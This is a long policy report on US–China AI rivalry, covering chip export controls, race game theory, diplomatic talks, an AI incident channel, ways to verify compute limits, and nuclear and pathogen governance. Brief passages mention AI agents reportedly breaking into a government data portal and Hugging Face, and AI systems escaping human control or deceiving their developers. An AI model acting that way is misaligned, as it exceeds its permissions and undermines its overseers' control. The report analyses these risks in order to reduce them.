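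Percentages from popularity rankings can make the gap between American and Chinese models look tiny. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. Stanford researchers reported this as a 2.7% gap. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56). Users asking everyday questions may also not notice differences that matter for cyberattacks or biology. A joint US–UK assessment found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

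### How much of the lead comes from the controls?

The United States would have more compute than China even if it sold chips freely. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for four Chinese rivals, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Epoch AI's estimate of where compute has gone gives a similar ratio, 7 to 1. Spending could therefore explain much of the difference in compute, although Chinese companies may also be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want.

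The timing is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's R1 came within five Arena points of the best American model in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, and the gap then widened. Controls may take years to have their full effect, since DeepSeek could still use H800s from before the 2023 tightening. But American companies also greatly increased their investment during the same period, which could also explain the wider gap.

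There is better evidence that the controls have some effect. People would not smuggle hundreds of thousands of chips if Chinese buyers could get good substitutes at home. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips delayed its next model, and that the company still used Western hardware to generate most of its answers to users.

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much further chip sales would shorten the US lead. If a 16-to-1 compute advantage, which is four doublings, produces a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. The 879,000 approved chips would have raised China's available compute by about a fifth and shortened the lead by less than a month. All 3.4 million requested chips would have shortened it by two or three months. These estimates assume that training compute grows in proportion to total compute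 and that the chips are spread across many companies. A single developer that received most of them could gain much more.

That estimate suggests the H200 decision matters less than either side claimed. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations warned that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The estimate and the warning can both be true, because the American advantage is so great that even a large purchase adds only a few months.

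### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang argued that America should keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and Lutnick saw merit in this. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei has a protected market and Chinese engineers learn to write software for Huawei's chips. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, shows that a switch to Chinese chips is possible. The memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, an advanced type of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

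Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap to both weaker chips and smaller numbers of them. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory that year and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

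These projections are evidence against the claim that controls have already backfired, but they provide little evidence about the 2030s. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and it now discourages purchases of American chips. Selling more H200s might slow Huawei somewhat, but it would probably not persuade Beijing to give up on self-reliance.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it already has. The controls can therefore delay a dangerous open-weight model, which gives hospitals and software companies more time to prepare.

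### Does a lead make anyone safer?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the clearest safety case for the controls. He argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. On this view, a longer lead gives democracies "the breathing room we need" (from his essay, quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

The argument depends on someone using the time for safety. Six months could be enough to test a model thoroughly or repair the flaws it finds in important software, but it is probably not enough to work out how to control systems far more capable than people. A company can also use the lead to build a stronger model sooner. Chip controls on China also don't stop an American company from losing control of its own AI.

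Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that people in Washington would ever consider the US lead large enough to slow down. When some told her that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, she asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing a race leads people to exaggerate China's strengths. A government could answer part of her objection by deciding in advance what it would do with a lead of a given size, such as requiring three more months of testing before release.

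The controls give Washington something to trade that Beijing wants. But in 2025 the United States traded chip sales for minerals, which did nothing for AI safety. The harm to cooperation looks smaller than critics feared. Trump and Xi met three days after BIS released the November rule and promised to work together more on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether they can turn that promise into limits both sides would keep.

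Controls could also affect the risk of war over Taiwan. If China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it may have less to lose from a conflict that destroys the factories. It is somewhat reassuring that in Epoch AI's economic modelling, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, because semiconductors include the ordinary chips in cars and appliances. That exposure would shrink as China replaced foreign chips with its own.

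## Can Washington and Beijing agree on limits?

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither had promised the other any limit on the models its companies may train or release. Both have reasons to want limits, since a system that escapes human control could harm people in either country. But each fears that the other would use a pause to get ahead.

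### Why rivals race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no danger). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The model also includes enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

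Armstrong and his colleagues then worked out the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Greater enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and having more teams can too, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. Their most surprising result is that information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind knows it must cut corners to stay ahead.

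A smaller example with two governments makes it easier to see when restraint pays. Suppose winning the race is worth W = 10 to each government, joint restraint is worth S = 6, and a disaster costs L = 30. Racing brings disaster with probability p. If the rival holds back, a government that races can expect (1 − p)W − pL, while one that also holds back gets S. Restraint is therefore better when

p > (W − S)/(W + L) = 4/40 = 10%.

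This calculation assumes that the rival keeps its word. Suppose instead that it may race in secret. If both governments race, each has an even chance of winning, the loser gets nothing, and the risk of disaster is the same as with one racer. A government that holds back alone then faces the same danger without any chance of winning, so against a rival that is certain to race, it does better by racing too. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability q, restraint pays only when

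q[p(W + L) − (W − S)] > (1 − q)(1 − p)W/2.

| Chance that the rival holds back | Restraint pays if the risk of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | about 13% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 0% | Restraint never pays |

The payoffs are invented, but they show why inspections matter. A government that estimates the risk at 25% would race if it thought its rival had a 20% chance of holding back, but would hold back itself if inspections raised that chance to 50%. These inspections need not cause the problem that Armstrong and his colleagues found, because they can reveal whether a rival is keeping a promise without revealing how good its models are.

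Two racers may also be more dangerous than one, because each cuts corners on safety to beat the other. If one racer alone brings a 10% risk of disaster, a second government is better off staying out, even without an agreement, if joining would raise the risk above about 23%.

The calculation uses the risk as leaders perceive it, which may differ from the actual risk. A president who thinks the danger is close to zero will race even if he trusts the other side completely. Trump called the fears a "hoax" in September 2026, so better inspections alone might not change his mind.

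### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technical risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At a meeting in Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). During that visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also write a "protocol", mainly to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors.

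The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Holding the AI dialogue alongside trade talks gives it senior officials and a regular schedule, but it also means that disputes over tariffs and chips could disrupt it. Neither Bessent nor He runs an organisation that tests AI models.

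Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the Chinese list of results, and *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (Tulsa Today, 2026) gives the American list. The lists match on the dialogue and the incident channel but use different names for the technology. The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ on a more important point.

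| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Missing from the list of results |
| AI in war (November) | No major military operation without human involvement | AI must stay under human control; armed forces not mentioned |

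The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had accepted the term Trump used. It said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term matters little unless officials later disagree about which systems the dialogue covers.

The difference over military AI matters more. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Beijing has not published a commitment about military operations that others could hold it to.

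The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"), from Centrum.cz, asks whether even Bessent's version would let a commander approve a whole operation or require confirmation of each strike. If one approval could cover an operation, a drone swarm could then choose hundreds of targets. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An outsider can't see whether a person or a program gave an order, and an army could change its software in minutes. The understanding may still hold in peacetime, because commanders want to control their own weapons. It would be hardest to keep in a fast-moving war, when waiting for a human might mean losing.

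### Did the November dialogue take place?

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or what the delegates said. The delegates may have met privately, or the governments may have postponed the session after the new American chip rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

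Talks between the two militaries are easier to follow. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month. The two sides agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow because of differing views within the US administration.

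### What the incident channel would need

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, noted that it is unclear how either government could convince the other that a break-in was not deliberate. OpenAI's agents have already entered an Australian government data portal, so such a scenario is easy to imagine.

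Officials can't use the channel until they decide what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about incidents involving the command of nuclear weapons.

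China is better prepared for the first step because its four-hour reporting deadline is already in force, while the US government depends largely on companies' cooperation and on state laws. OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and officials can't use a hotline until they know something has happened. The 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act would help, but it would still be slow for a crisis between nuclear powers.

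Secrecy may be harder to solve. A useful warning would reveal which systems an agent entered and how, and an attacker would want the same information. Each government might also hesitate to report an accident that exposed a weakness in its own defences. A first version limited to confirming or denying responsibility for an intrusion would avoid much of this difficulty, but each side would have to believe the other's denials.

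### What Trump and Xi want

The Trump administration rejects global rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump has also refused to ask American companies to slow down. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

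That argument is somewhat persuasive about Chinese hackers, but not about an American laboratory losing control of its AI. On a more cynical reading, "no global rules" may mean that Washington rejects only rules it does not write. The administration took two Anthropic models offline in June, so it accepts limits when it can set and lift them itself. It may therefore prefer a deal with Beijing to a UN treaty, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

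Xi sounds much more willing to cooperate. At the White House in September, he called for keeping AI under human control and for the two countries to learn from each other instead of guarding against each other, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Chinese officials have included loss of control in their national guidance since 2024, so the concern is not just for foreign audiences.

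But Xi has given up little by making these appeals. China is behind, so it would gain if the US slowed down, and Xi has not publicly offered a limit on Chinese training runs or invited inspectors into Chinese data centres. "Human control" can also mean control by the Communist Party. China's plan for AI applications to exceed 90% adoption by 2030 suggests little urgency about slowing down. An offer to cap China's largest training runs would be much stronger evidence of Xi's intentions than another speech.

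Each side also tends to see the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Officials who believe this about their rivals have less reason to make concessions, because they expect a better deal if they wait.

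### What American and Chinese experts expect

American specialists mostly expect narrow results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September agreements might be close to the most the US–China relationship can support, VOA reported. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home. But respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 survey most often picked a US–China agreement as the likely origin of any binding global framework.

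Chinese scholars tend to be more optimistic in public and want a broader agenda. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that officials could also discuss youth employment and other social effects of AI, and suggested handling chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Others don't accept that separation. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the friction caused by its new chip rules. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so its choice of experts is a poor guide to what Chinese specialists think in private.

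Scientists from the two countries have found more common ground on what AI should never do. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed several "red lines". They said no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its developers, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks. China's draft export controls of October 2026 mention some of the same abilities. However, the scientists could not bind their governments, and their red lines are useful only if someone can tell when a system has crossed one.

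In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed a more modest agreement on what developers must do before they release a system. This would suit both governments, because China already tests chatbots before launch and the United States has its voluntary reviews. Release is also easier to observe than training. Once a model is public, testers in the other country can examine it, though they can't tell from outside which tests its developer ran or what the company uses internally.

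### How could either side check?

A cap on training compute would be the easiest limit to verify, because very large training runs need many chips. The two governments could begin by counting them. Few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new one and track it to its owner. Chips already sold would be much harder to track. About 29,000 H100s, running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, could do 10^26 FLOP. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is ten times that many, so a chip count alone could not rule out a secret training run.

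Satellite images can help find large data centres, which need visible cooling equipment and power connections. Researchers use these features to estimate the centres' capacity from abroad. But the images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and researchers may miss a smaller site in an ordinary industrial building.

Inspectors at the site could learn more. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would give a record of its training runs to inspectors, who would rerun small parts and check that the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1% of the chips at a large site for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance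 of including at least one of them. The method works only at sites the inspectors know about, and no country has agreed to let a rival's inspectors use it.

Monitoring on the chip could reduce the need for site visits. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can provide cryptographic proof that they are genuine and run approved basic software, and Nvidia has software that can report their location. Neither tool can prove that a chip is not helping to train a forbidden model, and a government that owns the chips can open them up and try to defeat the monitoring. China is also wary of Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Washington would have the same suspicion of Huawei's chips.

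*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting separate monitoring devices next to the chips, which would avoid relying on either country's chip designers. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, three using hardware and three using people, including whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat several of them at once to cheat. Baker and colleagues concluded that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

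Whistleblowers need no new hardware, and they can report things that can't be detected from chips, such as a secret order to hide a project. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks at frontier developers. But a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspectorate about a secret training run could face prosecution for leaking state secrets, and an American who disclosed a classified project would also take a serious legal risk. A treaty could require both countries to allow confidential interviews with staff, though people might still fear for their jobs or families.

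With today's tools, the two governments could probably detect a very large training run at a known site if both allowed inspectors in. They could not reliably detect a run spread over many small sites or a model improved through distillation. No inspector could prove that a company had deleted every copy of a model's weights. A ban on AI systems improving their successors would be even harder to check, since the banned work might look much like ordinary programming.

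### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rather not depend on an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. States that expect this response would not try to build such AI. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend making the escalation steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

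The threat of sabotage looks effective in the two-government example. Suppose sabotage stops half of all attempts to race and has no other downside. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 on average, compared with 6 for restraint, even if there is no risk of an AI disaster. The threat could so deter a leader who considers AI risk a hoax and can't be persuaded by safety arguments.

The assumption that sabotage has no other drawback is doubtful, because an attack on another nuclear power's most valuable project could start a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur would have to act beforehand, based on a guess about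 how well a rival's research was going.

That guess could easily be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies who concentrate on data centres may miss an advance that comes from better algorithms. They may also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance, leading their government to attack without cause. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide or scatter its computers, which makes both mistakes more likely. Sabotage may also come too late if the developer has already copied the model's weights elsewhere.

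Accidents are also dangerous, because if both governments expect sabotage, an American AI agent that escapes into a Chinese data centre will look like the first step of an attack. Deterrence would therefore need a working channel for communicating about incidents and much of the same monitoring as a treaty. It may already discourage the most reckless projects somewhat, since any government planning one has to consider how its rivals would react. But relying on it as the main safeguard would mean accepting a risk of war to reduce a risk from AI.

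### What nuclear arms control can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union also began with communication, setting up a direct link between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis almost led to nuclear war. Their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, signed in 1972, mainly limited launchers, because satellites could see missile silos but could not count the warheads inside a missile. Inspectors gained regular access to missile sites only after a treaty in 1987. The two governments chose limits they could check and expanded them as their methods improved. They did this while remaining enemies, so poor relations alone don't make an agreement impossible. For AI, the same approach would mean starting with chips and very large data centres.

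Nuclear negotiators had more time, however. The talks that led to the 1972 agreement lasted about two and a half years. If training compute for frontier language models kept growing at its recent rate, it would rise roughly 56-fold in that time. A fixed cap could be out of date before anyone signed it, so an AI agreement would need a technical body with the power to revise the limits.

The United States and China are also less evenly matched than Washington and Moscow were by 1972, when the two had roughly comparable forces and could accept similar limits. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. Freezing both countries at their present level would make China's disadvantage permanent, while an equal cap low enough to restrain American developers would remove most of the American lead. China has resisted nuclear limits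 for a similar reason, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A cap on the size of any single training run might be easier to accept than a cap on each country's total compute, since both countries could still use their remaining chips for other work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI than the missile treaties, which covered weapons that governments owned. Private companies build frontier AI, and international inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the convention since 1997. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make such visits enforceable in the United States. An agreement with Beijing would probably need similar legislation before foreign inspectors could enter an American company's data centre, and a formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Trump could promise talks or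 an incident hotline without Congress, but a later president could abandon them just as easily.

Unlike a missile, an AI system could cause a disaster that nobody ordered, and its developers and government might be among the first victims. Each government therefore has a reason to restrain its own laboratories even if the other refuses to sign an agreement. How much that reason matters in practice depends on whether the two leaders believe the danger is real.

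## What do these governments control in nuclear and biological risk?

The US and Chinese governments together own about 4,300 usable nuclear warheads, and in each country a launch requires an order from the top leadership. They have less control over biological risk. They pay for much of the research on dangerous pathogens and license laboratories, but they don't own every laboratory, and a pandemic can also start naturally.

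### Who can order a nuclear launch?

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. If warning systems detected an attack, officers would connect the president with the defence secretary and senior commanders and explain the options. A military aide always stays nearby with a case that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president would choose one, prove his identity with codes from a card he carries, and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which would carry it out.

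The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress, says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Officers do not have to obey illegal orders, but the service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. A missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in perhaps half that time, so some analysts think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president could also wait, because American submarines would probably survive a first strike. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the laws of war are the only legal limit on a president's power to do so.

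The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a way to control the generals. The 1945 directive to bomb Japan cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, but did not mention President Truman (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Truman took control of further use that August. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. Knight-Boyle considers the president's authority largely a policy tradition, whereas the Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the role of commander in chief. If Knight-Boyle is right, Congress has more room to restrict it. Members have proposed several bills, including one that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared. None has become law, although 61% of Americans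 in a 2023 poll were uncomfortable with one person having this power.

Congress has much more say over which weapons exist. It funds the arsenal, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 would cost $946 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It has also required the Air Force, in permanent law, to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles and keep at least 450 launch sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* A president who wanted fewer would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. Just over a third of the senators voting can also block an arms control treaty.

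In China, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, gives the order to launch nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping chairs it and has the final say, according to a US Air Force research institute whose findings The Washington Times (2024) summarised. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes the account that the Chinese government gave to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026. According to that account, China's nuclear forces normally stay at a "moderate" level of alert, and the commission raises the level if another country threatens a nuclear attack and orders a counterstrike if one happens. The account does not explain whether Xi needs the agreement of the commission's other members.

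China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. Since 1967 its leaders have put strict central control ahead of the ability to fire quickly, as the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* explains. Separate storage makes an unauthorised launch difficult, and it makes China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first somewhat more credible. That promise may have limits, because Chinese officials have said privately that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably also consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival.

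The Pentagon also thinks China is preparing to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, which would give Xi as little time to decide as an American president has. Kristensen and colleagues accept that Chinese troops practise fast launches but do not think this proves a change of policy. They add that Xi's purges of the missile force make him less likely to hand warheads to its officers in peacetime.

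### How many weapons are there, and what limits remain?

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates about 4,400 for Russia and 620 for China. The United States and China therefore own about 44% of the usable warheads, and an agreement between them alone would leave out Russia's arsenal, which is the largest.

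China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would be about a quarter of the US or Russian stockpile. The projection seems to extend the growth of 2019–2023 in a straight line, although the Pentagon has since reported slower production. Earlier American forecasts were far too high. In 1984 US military intelligence thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated that it had a little over 200.

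Even the current count of Chinese warheads involves guesswork. SIPRI's press release says China has loaded hundreds of missiles into its new silos. The Pentagon puts the number at more than 100, and Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They can reach a total above 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to those silos.

No treaty now limits the size of any of these three arsenals. New START, the last agreement between Washington and Moscow, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty was already weak because inspections had stopped in 2020 and President Vladimir Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another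 year. The United States let the treaty lapse without replying, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia says it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the treaty's official data on deployed weapons are no longer available.

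Some weaker measures have survived. Russia says it remains committed to notifying the United States of missile launches and to keeping crisis links open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States proposed similar arrangements among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but had not won agreement by May. In July, China reportedly gave the United States little notice before test-firing a missile from a submarine.

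Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals. That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop its build-up only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. A cut that large would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China. Xi's statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The omission may not reflect a change in policy, but American diplomats could easily find out by asking.

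Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient". The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. Russia would probably agree more readily than China.

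### Who funds and regulates dangerous pathogen research?

In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of this research and can attach safety conditions to its grants. A separate law requires any laboratory, regardless of who funds it, to register with the government and accept inspections if it wants to keep certain pathogens, such as the Ebola virus.

Trump used the power over grants in Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 to restrict "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. He ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended it in the United States until his science office wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH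 told grant holders to identify affected work in their projects by the end of June, but the science office missed its September deadline. Researchers had to stop work that fell under a broad definition without knowing which experiments the government would eventually allow.

The order did not stop research funded by private companies or foundations. Trump asked for a strategy on that work within 180 days and told officials to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority to act.

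Rules on synthetic DNA have the same gap. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and someone could use it to rebuild a dangerous virus. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check the customer if they find a match. The Biden administration's 2024 framework required researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that screened. Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but that deadline also passed without a new version. In July 2025 he repeated the aim in his AI Action Plan, because AI could help people design pathogens. Buyers using private money can still choose a company that doesn't screen, unless Congress requires every seller to screen.

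China regulates this research through a general statute, the Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021. The law covers epidemics, laboratories, biotechnology, genetic data and biological weapons, and puts the Party's national security leadership in charge of coordination. It classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or file a record with the authorities. Private individuals may not buy or hold equipment and biological materials on a control list. Unlike American grant conditions, these duties apply whoever funds the research. The state also funds much of the work, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

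Foreigners can't easily tell how well officials enforce the law. In June 2025, scientists advising the World Health Organization (WHO) on the origin of Covid-19 said China had not shared genetic sequences from early patients or details about safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

Trump gave notice on his first day back in office that the United States would leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. He didn't need a vote in Congress, which had accepted in 1948 that the country could leave after a year's notice if it paid what it owed. Leaving freed the US from few obligations, because the WHO can't force a government to report an outbreak or admit inspectors. But the organisation lost its largest funder, and American officials lost their vote there. China remains a member and in May 2025 promised an extra $500 million over five years.

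### What did the 2022 Act achieve?

Congress defined catastrophic and existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act requires the government to assess such threats and account for them in its disaster plans. Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate, and emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that the criteria for choosing these examples are unclear.

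The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to RAND, where Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in October 2024. It covers the same threats, with AI as the emerging technology. It concludes that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. AI could add to the risk partly by making nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. The researchers found the evidence on AI much less certain than that on asteroids, and recommended a federal research programme to reduce such uncertainty.

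The Act's next step is a strategy for keeping civilians alive and supplied after a catastrophe, followed by an exercise to test it. The department does not appear to have published a strategy or held the exercise. Congress can require a report more easily than it can make a president act on it. In March 2025 Trump signed a separate order that called for a register of risks to national infrastructure, which could include some of the same threats. The order also moved more responsibility for disasters to states and cities, but few states could feed their people through a nuclear winter, the kind of disaster the Act was meant for.

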